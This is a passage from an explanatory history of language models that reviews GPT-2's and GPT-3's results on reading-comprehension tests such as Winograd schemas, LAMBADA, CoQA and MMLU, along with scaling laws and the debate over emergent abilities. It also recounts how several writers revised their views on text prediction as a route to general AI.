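Partial scoring uses only the last factor, here the probability of "is too big" after each version of the beginning. The first factor is the same for both candidates, so the methods differ only because full scoring also includes the middle one, the probability of the candidate itself. That factor can favour the wrong candidate, because the model predicts the candidate before it reaches the word that decides the question. Suppose that after "because" a model gives "the suitcase" a probability of 3% and "the trophy" 1%, but gives "is too big" twice as high a probability after "the trophy" as after "the suitcase". Full scoring favours the suitcase by 3 to 2, while partial scoring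 correctly favours the trophy by 2 to 1. Trinh and Le found that partial scoring generally worked better. With 14 language models combined, they got 63.7% of the schemas right, the record before GPT-2.

GPT-2 answered 193 of the 273 Winograd schemas correctly (70.70%). People score at least 92%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). In *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), Ruan, Zhu and colleagues got 52.0% from the larger version of BERT without fine-tuning and 68.1% after fine-tuning it on 1,882 similar sentences. The 52.0% may understate BERT's ability, because their test relied on its training in recognising which passage follows another and not on its ability to fill in missing words.

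Because the test has only 273 schemas, Radford and colleagues recommended a critical study of it, *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018). If ten systems guess at random on the test, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is more than one in three. Luck of that kind cannot explain GPT-2's 193 correct answers, but the model beat the previous record by only 19 schemas.

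Trichelair and colleagues also tested the second-largest of OpenAI's four models, the largest available to them because OpenAI had released the models in stages for fear of misuse. With partial scoring, this model got 69.2% of the schemas right, close to GPT-2's result. They also looked separately at 37 schemas in which one candidate goes better with the words around the pronoun. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to "get it repaired". People repair roofs much more often than trees, so word association is enough to find the answer. The model got 91.9% of these 37 schemas right and 65.7% of the others.

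A second experiment swapped the two candidates wherever the sentence still made sense. For example, one schema begins "Emma did not pass the ball to Janie", and swapping the names changes the right answer. The model's accuracy on these 131 schemas fell from 67.9% to 61.8%. It changed its answer, as it should have, in only 63% of them and chose the same name both times in the rest. Still, it scored 65.7% on the schemas without an easy association, which is clearly better than guessing, so it had some ability to use the whole sentence, though much less than the headline score suggests.

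In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored Winograd schemas more strictly by evaluating the twin versions of each schema together. They found that popular language models performed no better than chance without training on such sentences. They concluded that most of the field's progress on the schemas had come from supervised training. The schemas are therefore weaker evidence for comprehension in GPT-2 than the CoQA result.

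### Predicting the last word of a passage

LAMBADA needed no special format because its task is already next-word prediction. GPT-2 predicted 52.66% of the missing words correctly, compared with at most 1% for the language models of 2016 and over 95% for people. Most of its mistakes were words that could have continued the sentence but could not end it. Radford and colleagues then excluded very common words from its answers, which raised accuracy to 63.24%. OpenAI's announcement gave this higher figure, but the filter supplied a hint about the format of the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that an ordinary language model has no indication that the missing word is the last one in its sentence.

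The perplexity results do not depend on the filter. GPT-2's perplexity on the missing words was 8.6, compared with a previous best of 99.8. This means that encoding each missing word using GPT-2's predictions would take about 3.1 bits on average, down from 6.6.

All four models trained on the same text, so comparing them also shows where a larger network helped most. The table gives their perplexity on LAMBADA, on whole Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and on news sentences in shuffled order (the One Billion Word Benchmark).

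| Parameters | LAMBADA | Wikipedia articles | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1,542 million | 8.6 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Bits saved per word, smallest to largest | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The larger network's predictions improved most on LAMBADA, where guessing the missing word requires the whole passage, and least on text whose sentences had been shuffled out of order. This would be expected if comprehension matters greatly for predicting a few words and larger models learn more of it. The comparison is rough because LAMBADA's missing words are harder to predict than average, which leaves more room for improvement.

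GPT-2 also came close to human accuracy on the Children's Book Test, in which a system chooses among ten words to fill a gap in a story. It got 93.3% of common nouns and 89.1% of names right, compared with 96% and 92% for people. The ten options make this test much easier than LAMBADA, and even the smallest model got 87.7% of the nouns right.

### Summaries, translations and general knowledge

Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. People online often write this, short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief version of a long post. GPT-2 then wrote 100 tokens, and the researchers kept the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person.

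| Summary | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best trained system | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

By this measure GPT-2's summaries were barely better than random sentences. They tended to focus on the end of the article and to confuse details, such as how many cars had crashed. One article was about a Yemeni grandmother who fled her house with her family just before a missile hit it. GPT-2's summary described Yemen's civil war and a bombing campaign led by Saudi Arabia, but left out the family.

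But including the cue raised the score by 6.4 points. The network and the articles were the same with and without it, so the model must have learned from web pages what kind of text follows "TL;DR:", though it was much better at recognising the task than at performing it.

To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored 11.5 from French to English, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. The second result surprised the researchers because they had tried to exclude foreign pages from WebText. Using a language detector, they found only 10 megabytes of French in it, about one part in 4,000. Systems that learned without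 translated examples normally used about 500 times as much.

The difference between the two directions suggests that GPT-2 relied heavily on its skill at writing English. This reliance could produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. One French sentence says that a man's free hernia operation would let him work again. GPT-2 translated this as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel". It apparently mistook "travailler" (to work) for "travel", and it also made a positive statement negative.

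In the last test, GPT-2 had to answer factual questions without a document to consult. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and the prompt included sample questions with short answers. GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest model did no better than the 1.0% achieved by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Systems that could search for relevant documents got 30% to 50%. Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions without looking anything up and got 14 right.

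GPT-2 was more likely to be right when it assigned its answer a higher probability. It correctly answered 63.1% of the 1% of questions where it was most confident. Its confident mistakes were often the right type of answer. Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it named Janet Yellen, a former chair. Asked which state forms Montana's western boundary, it answered Montana. Both answers fit the question's subject but not the relation it asks about, much like answers produced by the "who" shortcut on CoQA.

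### Were the tests in the training data?

WebText, the 8 million web pages GPT-2 was trained on, may have contained some of the test material. Radford and colleagues checked for this by counting how many of the eight-word sequences in each test also appeared in WebText, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

Common test sets for language modelling shared 3.2% of their eight-word runs with WebText on average. They shared even more, 5.9%, with their own official training sets. The main comprehension tests came out as follows:

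- For CoQA, about 15% of the news passages were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on these. The researchers estimated that this raised the overall score by 0.5 to 1 point. The questions and answers could not have been there, because CoQA appeared in August 2018 and WebText contained no links from after December 2017.
- Of the 273 Winograd schemas, 10 had some overlap. Two of these matches were accidental, and only one schema appeared in a context that gave away the answer.
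- For LAMBADA, leaving out every passage with any overlap changed perplexity from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

So copied test material explains very little of these scores. The models' loss was also similar on WebText pages they had trained on and pages held back from training, which is more general evidence against memorisation. GPT-2 could recite the Gettysburg Address, but that speech occurs about 40 times in WebText.

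Matching runs of eight words cannot detect the same idea in different words. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of BERT and RoBERTa more loosely, for sentences that contained a schema's two key phrases close together and in the same order. For a schema about a man who couldn't lift his son "because he was so heavy", they found a sentence about a box too heavy to lift. After fine-tuning, BERT correctly answered 79.2% of the 53 schemas with a match in its training text and 69.5% of the other 220. In RoBERTa's much larger training text, which included an imitation of WebText, 252 of the 273 schemas had a match. Many probably also had one in WebText itself, which GPT-2 was trained on.

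It is debatable whether this counts as contamination. Exact copies of a schema didn't help the models, since the pronoun in the copy is just as ambiguous. The useful sentences were the ones that stated relevant facts about the world, for instance that heavy things are hard to lift. A system that learns only from text has to get this knowledge from such sentences, so their presence doesn't make the answer illegitimate. But a correct answer may depend on a closely similar sentence, and the model may fail without one.

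### What fine-tuned scores could not show

A score after fine-tuning also reflects what a model learned from the task's own examples. On the test of arguments, for instance, BERT learned to use the word "not" as a cue to the answer. GPT-2 was not trained on CoQA's examples, so it could not learn the crowdworkers' habits from them. Its ability to answer their questions must have come mostly from next-token prediction on ordinary web pages.

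The word "mostly" is necessary because some of the prompts included solved examples. Radford and colleagues called all their tests zero-shot, meaning that the model's weights did not change. Brown and colleagues, a team that worked on GPT-2's successor and included several of the same people, later called the term ambiguous because such tests often put solved examples in the prompt. GPT-2's prompts for translation and Natural Questions included them explicitly. Its CoQA prompts effectively did too, since they contained the conversation so far, with the correct answers to all the earlier questions, and an average conversation has 15 questions. Brown and colleagues preferred the term in-context learning, which means picking up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt.

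A handful of sentence pairs could not have taught GPT-2 French, so the examples mainly showed it which task to perform and how long an answer should be. That help still weakens the evidence that the model could work out the task for itself. The results on LAMBADA, the Winograd schemas and "TL;DR:" are better evidence, because those prompts contained no solved examples.

Testing GPT-2 without fine-tuning also showed that models can learn shortcuts from ordinary text, not only from badly made training sets. GPT-2 had learned that a name usually answers a "who" question. This rule is correct, and it improves prediction on many pages, so pretraining rewards a model for learning it. Picking the right name requires learning something harder that improves prediction less often.

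GPT-1 had needed a separately fine-tuned copy for each task, but GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate with the same weights, depending on the prompt. It did most of these tasks badly. Radford and colleagues wrote that its performance without fine-tuning was "still far from use-able" in practice. OpenAI described its reading comprehension as "rudimentary" and noted that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

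The model may have learned more than these scores show, because a different prompt might have drawn out more. The method also seemed capable of higher scores, because even the largest model had not learned all it could from WebText, and its loss on held-back pages was still falling when training stopped. OpenAI expected performance on the tasks to improve with more computation and data.

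## GPT-3 and the growth of comprehension with scale (2020 to 2023)

Less than a year after GPT-2, OpenAI researchers had formulas for how far a language model's loss would fall with more parameters, data and computation. The company then trained GPT-3, with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and tested whether comprehension improved as the loss fell.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of WebText. Three formulas fitted the losses closely:

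L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the amount of computation. The constants N₀, D₀ and C₀ come from fitting the formulas to the results. The formulas are power laws, so multiplying N by a given factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, however large the model already is.

Each formula assumes that only its own variable limits the model's performance. The formula for N applies to models trained on enough data until they stop improving. The formula for D applies to large models trained on a limited dataset and stopped before they begin to memorise it. The formula for C assumes that developers choose the best model size for each computing budget and have enough text to train it.

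Suppose a developer has ten times as much computation as before. The loss changes by a factor of

10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89.

With ten times the computation, a loss of 4 bits per token would fall to about 3.57 bits, and the perplexity from 16 to about 12. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to about 3.18 bits. Halving the original loss would take roughly a million times the original computation. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must eventually level off, because no model can predict text perfectly.

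The shape of a network affected its loss much less than its size did. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. A developer could therefore train a series of small models, plot their loss against their size, and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. But the curve forecasts only the average loss over all tokens. If comprehension matters for few of them, the developer cannot tell from the forecast which questions the model will be able to answer.

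### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on larger models. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

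Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum near the end. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop at that point, and this distorted their estimate of how to divide computation between model size and data.

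Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 82.3% of the questions correctly on RACE-h, a reading test drawn from high-school English exams, compared with Gopher's 71.6%. The comparison involved only two large models, but Chinchilla also did better on nearly all the other tests. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. So GPT-3 was much larger than it should have been for the computation used to train it, and the same computation could have produced better results.

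### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly filtered web pages with some books and Wikipedia. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than four times as many as training OpenAI Five. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and the losses stayed close to the power law.

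They tested all eight models without fine-tuning. A zero-shot prompt contained at most an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contained solved examples, typically 10 to 100. For LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, the few-shot format looked like this:

> Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend \_\_\_. → Bob
>
> Tom had left his umbrella on the train, so he went out to buy a new \_\_\_. → umbrella
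>
> Anna came home and opened the drawer, but somebody had taken the \_\_\_. →

The model continues the text after the last arrow, and the solved lines make it much more likely to produce a single word that fills the gap. GPT-2 had lacked this information on LAMBADA, so its developers had used a word filter instead. GPT-3 got 76.2% of the missing words right without examples and 86.4% with them. The smallest model did almost 20 points worse with examples than without them, so the ability to use a prompt like this had also grown with scale.

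It is less clear how much GPT-3 learned from such examples and how much they only helped it identify a task it had already learned in training. Examples of translation must have mainly done the latter, as they had with GPT-2. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was more likely to be learning from the examples when the task was artificial. In one such task, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. Web pages rarely contain this task, although the researchers could not rule out that some did. But GPT-3 correctly reversed the spelling of a word less than 1% of the time, however many examples the prompt contained.

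### How well GPT-3 understood what it read

The table compares GPT-3 with the best earlier systems, which were fine-tuned for each task except LAMBADA. The results for CoQA, SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP are F1 scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
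| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Winograd schemas (pronouns) | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC (a student questions a teacher) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA, compared with 55 for GPT-2 and about 89 for people. Both models had the earlier answers in the prompt, and neither was trained on the task. The 26-point improvement is some of the best evidence from this period that better prediction brings better comprehension.

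GPT-3's comprehension was uneven across the other reading tests. On RACE-h, where guessing among the four answers would score 25%, it got less than half the questions right. The prompt may have been part of the problem. Gopher scored almost 25 points higher with less than twice as much computation, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the two models' prompts had different formats.

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 when given 32 solved examples of each task. A fine-tuned BERT averaged 69.0 after training on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system reached 89.0. GPT-3 scored 92% on choosing the cause or effect of an event, such as why a body cast a shadow over the grass. But it scored only 49.4% on Word in Context, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers tried several ways of phrasing the task, and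 none worked well.

GPT-3 was also weak on ANLI, an entailment test made of items that had fooled earlier models. All the smaller versions scored about 33%, the same as guessing among three labels. On the last of the test's three rounds, the full-size GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system. Both tests involve comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that reading only from left to right put GPT-3 at a disadvantage on them. They suggested training a model of the same size that could use the text both before and after a word, as BERT did. In informal testing, they also found that GPT-3 had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

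GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to have seen test material in training, because it trained on far more of the web. OpenAI tried to remove this material beforehand, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers instead rescored GPT-3 on the test items that shared no 13-word sequence with the training text. The LAMBADA score changed by less than half a percent. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd schemas in some form, and the score fell by 2.6% without the flagged items. For SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP, the overlaps they inspected contained the source passages but not the questions or answers. So copying explains little of GPT-3's progress, though this method would miss reworded copies.

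### Did abilities appear suddenly?

Google's largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance on WiC. Like GPT-3, it predicted text from left to right, which until then had seemed to be why GPT-3 failed the test. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, trained with about a tenth of the computation, did not do clearly better than chance. By Kaplan's formula, a tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by only 11%.

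Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, and scores began to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears varies between models. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another model, both more than twice its size, did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

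In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of getting an answer of 10 tokens exactly right is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on 10 tokens |
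|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

An improvement in per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 is large, but the model still fails almost every time. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the exact-match score by 49 points. A graph of these scores would seem to show a sudden new ability even though the model had improved steadily. Errors within one answer are not independent, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the formula described the actual results reasonably well.

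"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether some abilities only seemed to appear suddenly because of how answers were scored. On arithmetic, GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions improved smoothly with size when scored by the number of wrong tokens in each answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest models sometimes got the whole answer right, which a short test would usually miss. The paper also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This percentage would be more informative next to the share of all BIG-Bench results that used those rules.

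The argument is convincing for long exact answers but less so for multiple choice, where a model does not have to get many tokens right. A model's choice on a single question changes abruptly when the correct option becomes the most probable. But if some questions are harder than others, these changes should occur at different model sizes, so the average score could still rise gradually. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks.

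Later work supports them on this point. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used gradual measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct option, on a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Performance still began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and changing the scoring does not remove that threshold. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), averaging over many training runs can also hide a jump. Runs that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, so the average rises gradually while each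 model changes sharply.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses another objection, unrelated to scoring. Lu and colleagues attributed the supposed new abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, a larger model may do better on a test mainly because it makes better use of the prompt, as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA.

Scoring explains many of the reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, takes the same view and leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works. The jumps that scoring does explain can still matter in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The original problem of prediction is only partly solved. Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the models' loss on the correct answers improved well before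 their scores did, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in ability and for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed only the sudden jumps. GPT-3's comprehension is emergent in the second sense even if it grew gradually, because OpenAI trained the model only to predict text.

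### The end of the Winograd challenge

As models grew, researchers ran out of tests that were hard enough for them. At a Winograd schema contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance. By November 2019, the best system scored 90.1% on the set of 273 Winograd schemas.

That record was a by-product of an attempt to make the test harder. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the original schemas contained spurious cues, so for *WinoGrande* they paid crowdworkers to write a much larger set. Other workers checked the sentences and approved about 53,000. To find remaining cues automatically, the researchers used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a vector and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these vectors. They removed sentences whose answers the classifiers could usually guess, and repeated the process until few such sentences were left.

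One sentence they removed says that a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, so matching their tone is enough to link "them" to the balls. A sentence they kept says that Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Neither name is paired with a positive or negative word, so a reader has to work out who had less time.

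People solved 94% of the problems left after filtering, and the best model solved 79.1%. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released the problems they had filtered out, as training data. After training on the full collection, RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas, though the researchers warned that such scores might overestimate the models' common sense. Models took somewhat longer to do well on WinoGrande itself. GPT-3 scored 77.7% with solved examples in the prompt, and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

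Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped build the original challenge, reviewed its history with three colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that the test had been natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. Its designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The schemas also covered a limited range of situations, and only one involved reasoning about what one person believes about another's beliefs.

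Their argument is strongest for systems that trained on thousands of similar sentences. It applies less directly to GPT-3, which scored 88.3% without such training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier criticism by Elazar and colleagues covered only fine-tuned systems. GPT-3's result is better evidence of a general skill, though its training text contained copies of schemas, which weakens the evidence a little. The reviewers suggested replacing collections of short questions with larger tasks, such as reading a long document and answering freely, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. These tasks are harder to mark automatically.

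### Exam questions in 57 subjects

MMLU, an academic test on which Wei and colleagues had also reported a jump in scores, replaced many older tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the test, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, including practice exams. A model often has to know the subject as well as understand the question, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor comprehension. Because the questions came from public sources, they were also more likely to appear in a model's training data.

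| | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Average human rater | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% |
| Gopher (2021) | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 67.6% |
| Estimate for human experts | 89.8% |

In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score on the MMLU benchmark would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla exceeded the second forecast in March 2022, fifteen months early. A year later, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, slightly below the estimated score for human experts. By late 2026, developers were measuring their best models mainly on expert-level knowledge and on tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days.

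## How researchers changed their minds about the route to general AI (2019 to 2023)

Between 2019 and 2023, some people came to see text prediction as a plausible route to general AI, though better scores on reading tests did not by themselves make it plausible. A model could do well on a school exam and still be unable to pursue a goal, something even DeepMind's first Atari agent could do. Several of the people who changed their minds published their reasons at the time. These statements are more reliable than later recollections because the writers did not yet know how language models would turn out.

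### Reactions to GPT-2

The week after GPT-2's release in February 2019, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, argued in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019) that modelling language necessarily involves modelling the world. OpenAI had published a selection of GPT-2's writing, including a battle scene that continued a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two characters in *The Lord of the Rings*. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, let the heroes win and gave them stirring speeches. But characters appeared and vanished for no reason, and the number of Rings changed.

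Alexander compared the story to a dream, and he thought the two were alike because GPT-2 and a dreaming brain work in a similar way. He believed that the brain works largely by predicting what it will perceive next, and that a dreaming brain predicts with nothing to correct it, much as GPT-2 does when it continues a prompt. In a follow-up post, he argued that if this is right, a better text predictor is a step towards general intelligence.

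This was an early and fairly strong statement, but it depended on a disputed theory of the brain, and Alexander admitted he did not understand parts of the neuroscience. The story was also weak evidence of a model of the world. Aragorn and Gandalf often appear in text near Legolas and Gimli, so word association could explain why they appeared in the story.

On March 21, 2019, five weeks after GPT-2 appeared, another observer wrote down predictions about a future GPT-3, and scored them when it arrived.

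| Question | Prediction in March 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 |
| How many parameters? | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 175 billion |
| What training data? | 400 gigabytes of text, plus pictures | 570 gigabytes of text, no pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, and turn text into pictures and pictures into text, at 70% of human level | Text only |
| Will OpenAI announce it? | Not publicly known until 2021 | OpenAI announced it in 2020 |
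| How much computation? | No idea | About 3 × 10²³ operations |

The forecaster correctly predicted a hundredfold increase in size but was much less accurate about abilities. The list did not include learning a new task from examples in the prompt, the ability that most impressed many readers of the GPT-3 paper. One person's correct predictions are also weak evidence of how common such expectations were, since forecasters who did badly had less reason to publish their results.

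### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 prompted a much stronger statement from Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, argued that researchers already had most of what they needed. Once they have a type of network that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger versions on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. He called this the strong scaling hypothesis. He had been highly sceptical of such ideas since 2004, when no known algorithm could have made use of the extra computing power. Now he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." (He has revised the essay several times since 2020, and some of its examples are more recent.)

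Gwern already knew the argument that perfect text prediction would require understanding. He thought it was logically sound but had never found it convincing, because computer scientists know many methods that would solve any problem given impossible amounts of computation. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or a network might have used all its capacity on facts and surface patterns. He changed his mind because GPT-3's loss kept falling as forecast, at a size where he had expected the gains to shrink, and because the model could learn tasks from its prompt.

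He also suggested why larger models might learn general methods. A network can answer sums by storing examples or by learning a procedure for addition. Storing examples is easier at first, and a table of tens of thousands of sums may take up less room than the procedure. But the web contains more sums than a network can store. As training continues, the table grows and still fails on new sums, until the procedure can lower the loss using less capacity. On this view, small models and narrow datasets leave a network with shortcuts like those BERT learned from MNLI, while a large model trained on varied text has to replace them with general methods.

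GPT-3's arithmetic fits this explanation fairly well. With solved examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, although they looked only for sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus". They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. A model that had only memorised single-digit sums would also fail to carry, as some readers objected, but it would get far more answers wrong than GPT-3 did, because about 70% of random three-digit additions require carrying from the units or the tens.

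Gwern overstated how much prediction had improved. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits per token and the second is in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In bits, GPT-3's loss was about 2.5, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The error does not weaken his argument, since he thought that small improvements in prediction could bring large gains in ability.

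Gwern thought text prediction was a big part of general AI, but not all of it. He imagined a model 100 times larger that also trained on video and images and served as the core of a reinforcement learning agent with thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added a note that this had roughly happened.

### Irpan's revised forecast

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, changed his mind less, and by an amount that is easier to measure. He defined general AI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work. He revised his 2015 forecast in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020).

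| Chance that general AI exists | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan said he chose the exact years by gut feeling. GPT-3 accounts for only part of the change in his forecast. He had already revised it before people began experimenting with GPT-3, and he did not think the model justified a radical revision by itself. He had decided that his 2015 forecast was too confident and that he had neglected how much better research tools would become. He had also raised his estimate of computation's contribution to progress towards general AI from 50% in 2015 to about 65%.

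His most important reason concerned human labour. In 2015 the successful systems learned from labelled examples, so he had expected labelling to hold back progress. He calculated from two studies of scaling that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, and few organisations could pay people to label that much. Reward functions also require human labour, as OpenAI had found with Universe, and someone has to check that the agent isn't earning rewards without doing the task. GPT-3, however, learned from unlabelled web text.

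Irpan said his biggest change was that he could now imagine a route to general AI, whereas in 2015 he would have had no idea how to build it. In 2020 he described a scenario in which a language model became a valuable product, its revenue paid for larger models, and those models also learned from images and sound. AI companies have since followed much of this path. Irpan thought the scenario was worth taking seriously but unlikely, because many things had to go right. In particular, he suspected that learning without labels might work much better for language than for anything else.

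### The argument they had in common

Leo Gao, a co-founder of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, proposed in 2020 that developers could build an early form of general AI around a language model. He conceded that GPT-3, like AlphaGo and the chess computer Deep Blue, was impressive in one domain, and that it could not remember earlier interactions or pursue goals. But he thought language differed crucially from a board game, because a language model has to capture information about the whole world rather than just a board, and other software could then use that knowledge.

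Alexander, Gwern, Irpan and Gao made largely the same argument but weighted its parts differently. People write about nearly everything they care about, so a model that predicts their writing well must learn something about all of it. Prediction also gives a model far more feedback than rewards do, as LeCun had argued in 2016. And a model that understands instructions can start a new task from a sentence in its prompt, without a new reward function or another training run.

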